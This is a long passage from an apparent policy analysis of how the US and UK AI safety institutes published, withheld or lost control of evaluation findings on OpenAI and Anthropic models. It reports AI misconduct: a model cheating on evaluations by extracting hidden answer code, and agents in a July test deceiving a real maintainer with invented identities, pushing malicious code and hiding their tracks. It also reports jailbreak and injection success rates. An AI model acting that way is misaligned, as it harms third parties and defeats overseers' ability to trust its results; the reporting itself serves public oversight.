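Some of the gaps in those reports may have nothing to do with the companies. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged the help of experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security in the US biology tests of o1, and security officials have their own reasons to keep biology findings quiet. The UK institute was working out how to share findings that might involve national security even with developers. So when it withheld its biology results, the objection could easily have come from inside government.

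### What "shared with" means

The institutes state on their web pages that they shared their findings with each company before the company released its model. This does not show that the company cleared the report.

The o1 technical report more precisely describes what OpenAI received as "initial findings", meaning results and not necessarily a draft of the text. The institutes also had a good reason, unrelated to wording, to share findings before launch, since this gave the companies a chance to act on any warning in time. Early notice also gave OpenAI and Anthropic time to dispute a result or prepare a response. Whether they had any further rights is unknown.

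The harsh findings on Sonnet, including that people could "routinely" get past Anthropic's safeguards, don't show that Anthropic lacked a veto. It could have had one and chosen not to use it, as a company appears to have done in at least one well-documented case.

### What METR tells its readers

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR wrote in the first paragraph that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". In a footnote, METR explained that, under an informal understanding between the two, OpenAI would check for confidential material, not approve conclusions about safety. METR said it made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended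 on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The evaluation that OpenAI approved included unfavorable findings. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating was common enough to make the main measurement unreliable. That measurement estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

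An embarrassing report can still be published when the company has a right of approval. METR could describe the changes it made after OpenAI's review, but readers can't know whether the prospect of a review made its first draft milder. The account of the review is also METR's own, though lying about it would have been unwise with OpenAI's lawyers reading.

METR labels each report on its *Evaluation reports* page either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The UK and US institutes could do the same with almost no effort. The opening pages of the o1 report, where a reader would expect such a note, mention the sharing of findings but no rights of review. In September 2025 the UK institute thanked OpenAI and Anthropic for non-public tools and safeguard details, but did not mention whether any conditions were attached.

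### Six explanations for the September 2025 form

In 2024 the institutes themselves published a named safeguard failure, but in 2025 they left such disclosures to the companies. Some popular explanations don't account for this change.

If a contractual right of approval kept the institutes from publishing findings, they should have been most restricted on unreleased models and freer on released ones. Yet the US institute published no findings from its attack on the released version of ChatGPT Agent, even though OpenAI's general terms give outsiders the most freedom with released products. Those findings may still have counted as confidential, because the institute had used early access to learn how the product worked.

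The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation, because the joint reports came out after the US institute had signed its August 2024 agreements, and there is no public evidence that the companies later obtained stricter terms. A company can also have a veto without writing the text itself, as METR's reports show. A contract might explain why an institute's account lacked detail, but it doesn't explain well why there was no account at all.

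An institute might also have kept quiet because it wanted access to the next model. If so, it would be expected to be polite about companies that cooperate and blunt about those that do not. The UK page of September 2025 fits this explanation because it thanks both companies and mentions no fault. In a parliamentary exchange in June 2026, a minister said the institute was "very well respected by developers" and that this was why it had early access, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Companies can refuse access, as Anthropic reportedly did in the case described by ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

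But the institutes needed access just as much in 2024. They may have had more to lose by 2025, when the companies were giving them internal tools and safeguard designs, which would help explain a softer tone. In 2026, though, the UK institute published its own accounts of failures in OpenAI's models, so fear of losing access does not seem to have silenced it for good.

Trade secrets fit the timing better. In 2024 testers mostly attacked a model from outside, but by 2025 some had seen the inside of a safeguard and knew far more that they could not repeat. This would also explain why the companies did the writing, because Anthropic can decide to tell the public that it restructured its safeguards, while a government institute that learned this in confidence has to ask permission. Trade secrets do not explain the missing numbers, since a success rate or a count of testers' hours reveals almost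 nothing about how a filter works.

All the accounts omit working prompts and methods, which is expected whoever writes them, because publishing these could help attackers. That danger is not a reason for a company to write the account instead of a government, because the institutes dealt with it in 2024 by giving attacks anonymous labels.

The US institute's new mandate to support American industry is a strong candidate explanation for its text, since an agency with that job could be expected to praise the repairs and leave others to describe the faults. The mandate dates from June 2025, before NIST's September page, which described the institute's work as protecting "American AI innovations" and the private sector. The page's last paragraph closely follows the wording of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the UK, which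 gives the two institutes a shared mission "to promote secure AI innovation" and, in the same list, includes the promotion of AI exports.

The mandate explains the UK institute's behaviour much less convincingly. OpenAI and Anthropic are not British, and the UK page had the same form as the American one. The British government hoped for investment and better public services from both companies, as its memoranda show, but it signed them well before the UK institute began publishing its own critical findings about OpenAI's models in 2026.

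Convenience is probably part of the reason both institutes published a short page with links rather than a joint report. The UK institute drafts its reports in advance, which works much better for a fixed model than for safeguards that are constantly being repaired. A joint report would also have needed two governments to agree on a text, and probably two competing companies to check it.

Convenience is a weak explanation because it can account for nearly any short document. It also does not explain why neither institute added a sentence about its findings. NIST could have copied such a sentence from OpenAI's post.

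Trade secrets and convenience together explain the UK institute's choice reasonably well, and the wish to keep access probably influenced its tone. For the US institute, the mandate probably mattered too. Both institutes may have been subject to a veto, but the September 2025 accounts can be explained without one.

### The DeepSeek report, five days later

On 30 September 2025, five days after it referred readers to the companies' posts, the US institute published a long and critical evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, gives the kind of safeguard numbers that are scarce in the companies' posts. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that model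 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

Favouritism could explain the contrast with DeepSeek, and Lutnick's comment that "American AI dominates" fits that explanation, but almost every other explanation predicts the same contrast. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so the institute needed no contract and had no access to lose. It also held none of DeepSeek's secrets, and the president's AI Action Plan had ordered it to publish evaluations of Chinese models. It is impossible to tell from the comparison which of these differences mattered.

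It weakens two of the explanations. The institute evidently did not think publishing a jailbreak's success rate was too dangerous, even for a model whose downloaded copies nobody can recall. It also had enough staff that month to test seven models on 19 benchmarks and write up the results, so a lack of capacity is hard to believe, unless the DeepSeek work took up everyone's time.

METR's list of reports helps test the charge of favouritism. Between September 2024 and November 2025, METR marked three reports "No company involvement", and all three were about Chinese models. METR has no duty to promote American industry, so this pattern can arise simply because Chinese companies release models that anyone can download. The US institute's criticism of DeepSeek therefore needs no special explanation. However, METR also published reports in its own name on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so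 the US institute's silence about the American products still needs explaining.

A fairer test would involve an American model that the institute could examine without permission. The DeepSeek evaluation included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also free to download. It also included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which were already on sale and were among the products in the companies' September posts. The institute's announcement compared DeepSeek with the American models but did not discuss their weaknesses individually. This gives some support to the mandate as an explanation, because the institute could test gpt-oss without early access or a contract to protect that access.

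In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, NIST published scores for named OpenAI and Anthropic models, including a maths contest on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92% and DeepSeek 97%. Evidently no general ban prevented NIST from naming American companies, or even from showing one of them behind a Chinese rival. But these were capability scores for products already on the market, and a maths score is much less embarrassing than a broken safeguard.

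### The charge of capture, and the replies

The suspicion of *capture*, in which an oversight body comes to serve the industry it oversees, predates the September posts. When OpenAI promised the US institute early access in 2024, TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI* asked in its headline whether this would improve safety or "just let it write the rules". The article noted that OpenAI spent more than three times as much on lobbying in the first half of that year as in all of 2023, and that government approval would help the company win trust. Its writer found both an innocent and a self-interested motive plausible.

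The House of Commons science committee has raised related concerns about the government as a whole. In a letter to ministers, it asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. It also expressed concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role. That is a fair worry about people moving between government and industry, but it is not evidence that a company changed a test report.

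The UK's AI Security Institute says in its defence that it has no stake in the result. *Early lessons* argues that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because of their independence and "absence of conflicts of interest". In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute never endorses a model's safety. That answers the complaint about a stamp of approval, at least formally, but a company can still get much of the benefit of an endorsement by announcing that the government tested its product.

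OpenAI's defence is more about private testers than governments. OpenAI wrote that it never makes payment to testers depend on their results, and that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It also pointed to critical work that outsiders had published after this review. Anthropic's published safeguards are more technical. According to the Future of Life Institute, its outside evaluators use settings that prevent the company from storing the content of their tests, so it cannot use that content to prepare its next model for the same questions.

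These are good answers to a charge of bribery or cheating, but weaker answers to the charge that the institutes depend on the companies for access. In 2024, Ilott and Leung came close to conceding this dependence when they welcomed the government's plan to give the UK institute a basis in law, describing it as a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for its work. Almost a year later, ministers were still describing the testing as voluntary.

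## The UK institute publishes named results and loses early access

In September 2025 the UK institute referred readers to OpenAI and Anthropic for its own findings. Ten weeks later, on 26 November, it again published results on named models, in a post about alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. The post is listed on the AI Security Institute's web page *Updates on AISI's work*, where no title or summary from the previous eleven months gives a result for a model from either company.

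A steady run of named results began in April 2026.

| Date | OpenAI or Anthropic models | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber skills |
| End of April | GPT-5.5 | Cyber skills |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | Attacks on simulated networks |
| Early August | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Unsanctioned actions on the live internet |
| 28 September | GPT-6 Astra | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |
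| 23 October | Mythos 5 | Why it misbehaved in July |
| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | An attack on a hardened simulated network |

The April post reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

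In May, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts. By the formula from the o1 report, that 30-point gain has a standard error of about 22 points, so it could easily be luck. The same version also succeeded in three of ten attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. This is better evidence of progress because no earlier model had succeeded on it.

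Digital Watch also listed the models that GPT-5.5 was compared with. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. If there were 21 tasks, as the margins of error in OpenAI's system card imply, GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview was equal to less than one task. The institute also reported that GPT-5.5 completed the attack on The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. The system card had listed one complete attack, and the difference is probably due to a later run.

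These capability results were fairly comfortable for the companies. The institute's account of its own July accident was not.

### The July incident

In late July 2026, AI agents that the AI Security Institute was testing tried to deceive and attack real people. The institute disclosed this in early August in its *Incident Report* (2026), a long post with a separate technical report.

The test was meant to compare an existing *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. Staff ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all, and gave each agent a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. To measure the models' full ability, they switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and gave the agents access to the open internet.

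In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. Staff counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

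On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it had depended on someone paying attention.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These counts don't establish a difference between Anthropic's model and OpenAI's, because the usual calculations assume that each run is independent, and some agents here reused what earlier ones had left. The institute also traced most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent. The post does not name the other five models, which took none of the actions, so readers cannot tell which products behaved well.

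The institute blamed itself for part of this. In some runs, staff had set up the task wrongly, so it appeared to the agent to be impossible within the rules. Staff had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet, and had no monitoring designed to watch a test as it ran. The institute had considered internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and conceded that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". These mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

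When the institute published, its staff still could not say when an agent understood that its targets were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. The evidence in the agents' records was mixed.

### Who wrote the August account, and what they had at stake

The institute wrote the August post as "we", with no individual signature. It named both companies' models in the fourth paragraph and gave the count for each. Unlike the companies' own posts of September 2025, which usually followed a finding with a fix by the company, the institute's post did not follow its finding with one by Anthropic or OpenAI. It listed the institute's own remedies, which were tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution.

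Before publishing, the institute told GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, about the agents' activity. It also wrote that it was working with Anthropic and OpenAI to investigate further. It did not say whether either company had read a draft or had a right to ask for changes. It could have disclosed this in one sentence, and METR had included such a disclosure in its report on the same OpenAI model less than two months earlier.

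A government author can also have a stake in the wording. The institute described itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and said the incident happened in a "controlled evaluation". This wording is generous, given that agents spent days contacting strangers before anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote more bluntly that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies while running an evaluation". His description and the official post's title, which refers to "unsanctioned agent behaviour", are both accurate, but only his makes the institute responsible.

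Much of the press coverage started from the official wording. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, for example, quoted the institute's phrase about "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. That is hard to believe, because the report is a 35-page technical document in which a government body sets out its own errors.

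The institute planned to have METR carry out an independent review, though the two had not yet agreed on its scope. In October the institute published two follow-up posts, one on its new security measures and the other on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic accepted some responsibility in August, saying that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. The company paused some outside cyber tests and tightened containment. It later reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. It warned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. Readers could therefore learn of the failure from the government and of the improvement from Anthropic.

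The institute's September post on GPT-6 Astra was just as direct. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reported a rate well above the 12% that OpenAI's system card had given for runs without explicit instructions about the internet. The gap may come from different settings or a different way of counting, but customers who read only the card saw the lower figure.

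### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest cyber range in every run they completed.

Zero Energy simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders of earlier ranges deliberately left a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy has none, so a model had to find a flaw the designers had missed.

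| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solution | No solution |

An unrelated fault in the computing infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and headlines reported both figures.

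The result is much stronger statistical evidence than the small gaps in the 2024 reports. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 75%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be 0.75¹², or about 3%. However, all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they show that the model can reliably beat Zero Energy but not how often it would beat a different network of similar strength.

The test conditions also limit the result. Staff had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse, and internet access was off throughout. The network had automatic security controls but no human team watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the models would escape notice. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

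A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first getting into the network. The evidence is therefore stronger on what the models can do inside a network than on whether they can get in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

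Because of some of these limits, the result may understate the models' abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, and the institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Thesis9 also corrected a popular exaggeration that the model had done in five hours what took people five months. People spent the five months building the network, and nobody has reported how long a human attacker would need.

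*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also names no individual authors. The institute's page for the report credits its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team and does not indicate whether OpenAI read the text before publication. The abstract states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, but omits the setup error and the missing defenders. Of these three caveats, the one in the abstract matters most to OpenAI, but it also matters most to anyone who wants to know what the public version can do, so its place there is not evidence of company influence.

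OpenAI had less reason to resist this report than the September one. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, it had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber risk, its highest level. Two weeks later, the institute wrote that its results supported that rating. OpenAI separately told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards than those on the version the institute tested.

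The NCSC issued a public warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), alongside the report. Companies and hospitals can act on such a warning by repairing their systems, which gives ministers a good reason to allow the publication of cyber results.

### Safeguards and biology

The institute has published far less about the safeguards of named products. The clearest exception in 2026 was its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which it reported alongside that model's cyber scores. Otherwise it described its methods without identifying the products. In February it announced an automated technique for defeating "the best defended systems", and in July it summarised early lessons from attacking the internal monitoring of "frontier AI companies". The institute named no company in either summary on its list.

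Named results are even scarcer in biology. In October 2026 the institute published posts on protein models that anyone can download and on whether coding agents could rebuild biological software from a research paper. No title or summary on its list gives a biology result for a named OpenAI or Anthropic model. In 2024 the institute withheld its biology findings on Sonnet and o1 "at this time", and there is still no sign that it has published them.

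SecureBio, a private group, has shown that testers can publish some findings. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published the day after the Zero Energy results, summarises tests of the same OpenAI model's biology skills and safeguards. SecureBio found no distinct jump in ability, but it did find that an early version without OpenAI's outer layer of filters rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused them all along.

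SecureBio reported the failure together with its fix, as the companies did in their 2025 posts, but SecureBio was the tester and could check the fix. The UK institute's biology tests can draw on secret government knowledge, but the institute could publish a one-sentence conclusion like SecureBio's without revealing any of it.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

By early September 2026 the institute was reporting company failures in its own words. It then lost early access to some models. Anthropic did not let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. People familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that it had caused concern inside the institute and elsewhere in government, Ticong reported on 10 September.

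Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, but it lets approved researchers do cyber-security and biology work that Fable blocks. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, because such work could also be misused. It said it was working with the US government to add more American and foreign partners "as quickly as possible". Anthropic does not seem to have publicly explained why it left out the UK institute in particular.

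The restriction to American organisations does not fully explain the decision, because Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 in a similar way after a US government review and the UK institute still got to test it. Ticong asked why Mythos 5.1 was different. There were at least two plausible answers: the US government might have objected this time, or Anthropic might have hesitated to give a newer model to testers who had exposed real people to its predecessor six weeks earlier.

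Politico published evidence for the first answer on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Politico also reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

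The timing was awkward. Kelly pointed out that on 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had met in New York the same day.

A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Reuters reported the same reason in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Presumably, the concern is that a model good at finding software flaws is a threat to anyone who has not yet repaired them. The official also said the policy existed "because they're American companies" and had applied to every new frontier model.

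If that last claim is accurate, the policy had not always stopped the UK institute from getting models before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra included UK findings when the model was released on 3 September, so the institute had received it early. Either the Americans had finished testing it first, or the rule was applied less consistently than the official suggested.

Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but did not say whether it would get the model later.

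On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request, so American developers could again give the institute models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described this as a softer stance on international safety work but gave no official explanation. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for the UK. "Ban" is too strong, since Politico described a request to two companies about voluntary testing. Still, Bloomberg reported that earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so neither company could assume it could refuse without consequences.

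The institute had clearly regained early access to OpenAI's models by November. According to Constantin, it ran its Zero Energy tests on GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, a few days before OpenAI released the model. It is less clear whether the institute regained early access to Anthropic's models. Its posts up to late October include no result on Mythos 5.1, and in December it wrote only that it expected to test other companies' models on Zero Energy "in the future".

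### Deciding what there is to report

A right to edit or block a report matters only once there are findings to report. Whoever decides whether the institute gets a model can prevent a finding without reading a draft, asking for a deletion or leaving a trace in the text. The institute could have full control over the text of the Zero Energy report and still have no Claude results to include.

Customers learned in December that two OpenAI models could take over a hardened network, but not how Anthropic's newest models would have done. Some will conclude from that gap that Claude is safer and others that it is less capable, but the test supports neither view. It is not known whether Anthropic withheld a model from this test or the institute had not yet tested one.

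After release, the institute could presumably have tested Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, but the blocks would have prevented it from measuring what the underlying model can do. The tests on Zero Energy depended on OpenAI's willingness to supply versions with the safeguards off.

Control over access also differs from a contractual veto in who can use it. OpenAI's terms for private testers give OpenAI the right of approval. In September 2026 the White House, a third party, tried to decide when the UK government could test American models, and at least one company seems to have complied. British ministers had no legal power to insist on access because the testing was still voluntary.

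None of this shows that anyone was punishing the institute for criticism. The reported request was for the Americans to test first, and it covered both OpenAI and Anthropic, though Anthropic's model had behaved far worse in July. Nobody quoted in the reports mentioned the institute's publications. The July incident could have made the institute look careless with dangerous models, which would be a reason to withhold one whether or not the institute published its results.

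OpenAI's conduct is evidence against retaliation. The institute published its adverse result on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's story, while the White House request was apparently still in force. Six weeks later, OpenAI gave it the next Astra model before release, with the cyber safeguards switched off.

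## The US institute stops publishing

In 2026, the US institute lost much of its control over its own results, while the UK institute published more about named models. The pressure on the US institute came from inside the US government. No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic asked for this pressure, and OpenAI called for a stronger institute a week before news broke that officials had told the institute to stop publishing.

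### New agreements and a run of directors

In May 2026 the US institute announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the institute had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Nobody has disclosed the new terms, so it is unclear whether they changed any rules on publication.

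Even the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The institute therefore published the joint reports of 2024 by choice, and later officials could stop publishing without breaking a promise to the public.

In an August letter, Representative Ro Khanna cited press reports that the institute had removed documentation about its testing agreements with companies. The letter is on the website of the Democratic members of a House committee on competition with China (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

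The institute had little stable leadership to defend its work. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, led it for four days in April. Khanna wrote that many people blamed his departure on the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and left in July after about three months. Khanna wrote in one paragraph that Fall resigned and in another that the White House removed him. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became the institute's acting director.

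### What Executive Order 14409 covers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. He put three bodies in charge of the work on advanced models: the Treasury, the government's civilian cyber-security agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role. The order does not mention the US institute.

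The agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Under the next sentence of the order, the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, but it is unclear which determination this means. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, took it to mean that the director decides when to share assessments. Breaking Defense (2026) instead reported that the NSA would define which models are covered.

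The second reading fits the wording better. The preceding sentence directs the agencies to "determine the threshold" for covered models, and "determination" most naturally refers back to that. Budd's reading is possible, because the words about sharing come immediately before "such a determination" and somebody has to decide what is appropriate. On either reading, the order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers and does not mention the public.

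The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations that would get it early to strengthen their defences. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that an earlier draft had called for 90 days.

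This access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Depending on how officials wrote those requirements, a company could have a contractual right to stop the government from speaking publicly about its model. The order leaves the details to the framework, which the government has not released.

Breaking Defense also wrote that companies could not opt out of the NSA's assessments. That is plausible for a model already on sale, since the order does not require the developer's consent to benchmark it. For an unreleased model, the NSA would normally need the developer to hand it over, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The White House's summary of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process against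 which "industry may assess their models", which sounds even more voluntary.

The order doesn't forbid the US institute from publishing. The classified process covers only cyber skills, so the order doesn't classify findings on biology or on whether a model's safeguards work.

### The reported instruction

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials. His White House office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic to delay giving models to the UK institute.

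The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and nobody has published the instruction, so its exact scope is unknown. The institute was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The change affected what the public would learn, but nobody has reported that it stopped any tests.

Some officials thought the order gave work the institute was already doing to a new group. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. This suggests that a contest between agencies contributed to the pause, along with fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons.

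The pause continued past 1 August, the deadline for the order's main tasks. On 8 November, the Associated Press story on ABC News reported that the institute had "stopped publishing its research". Officials may regard the order as still unfinished, but more than three months after the deadline, "pause" no longer seemed accurate.

Three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led it to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit discussed below, described the directive as the first use of that export-control authority to control access to an AI model. The bureau lifted its controls on 30 June. The government does not appear to have published a test result that would let customers judge whether the suspension was justified.

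### A framework that only insiders have read

In early August a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was complete. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that talks on the next steps had begun. The official acknowledged that the framework was not classified but declined to reveal its contents, reportedly saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

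Officials reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August, according to Fortune (2026). The companies under test could therefore learn rules that their customers could not see. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Fortune could not establish whether the reason was national security or that the administration didn't want outsiders' views.

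Some of the critics were not opponents of the administration. In the Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, described final agency decisions of this kind as "textbook public records". He filed his own request for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets people ask for government records. Theresa Payton, a White House technology official under George W. Bush, said nobody had a good understanding of what would get a company's model into trouble.

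Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had filed its own request by 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unreleased on 10 September. The government then produced 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, welcomed the quick response but wrote that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

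On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework's text and the legal authority for it. On 30 October the government refused to hand over any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

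The fullest public description of the withheld records is in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which works from the government's letter and index:

| Withheld records | Pages | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a cyber-security information law, internal deliberation |
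| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters naming trusted partners, June to September | 46 | National security, the same information law, confidential business information |

The government's claim about the framework is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and the official had acknowledged that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it afterwards, or the official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim in the documents it reviewed.

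The government withheld the names of trusted partners, arguing that it had drawn them from confidential customer lists submitted for national security purposes. Protecting a company's customer list is a normal reason for secrecy, but here it also prevents the public from learning who gets a powerful model first.

If Protect Democracy wins its lawsuit, the framework's text could show whether the government had promised companies not to disclose what it found, or had given them a right to review its findings. The public can't learn this from the testing agreements, which are unpublished. Winning would not give the public any test results, and Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds.

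### The case for secrecy

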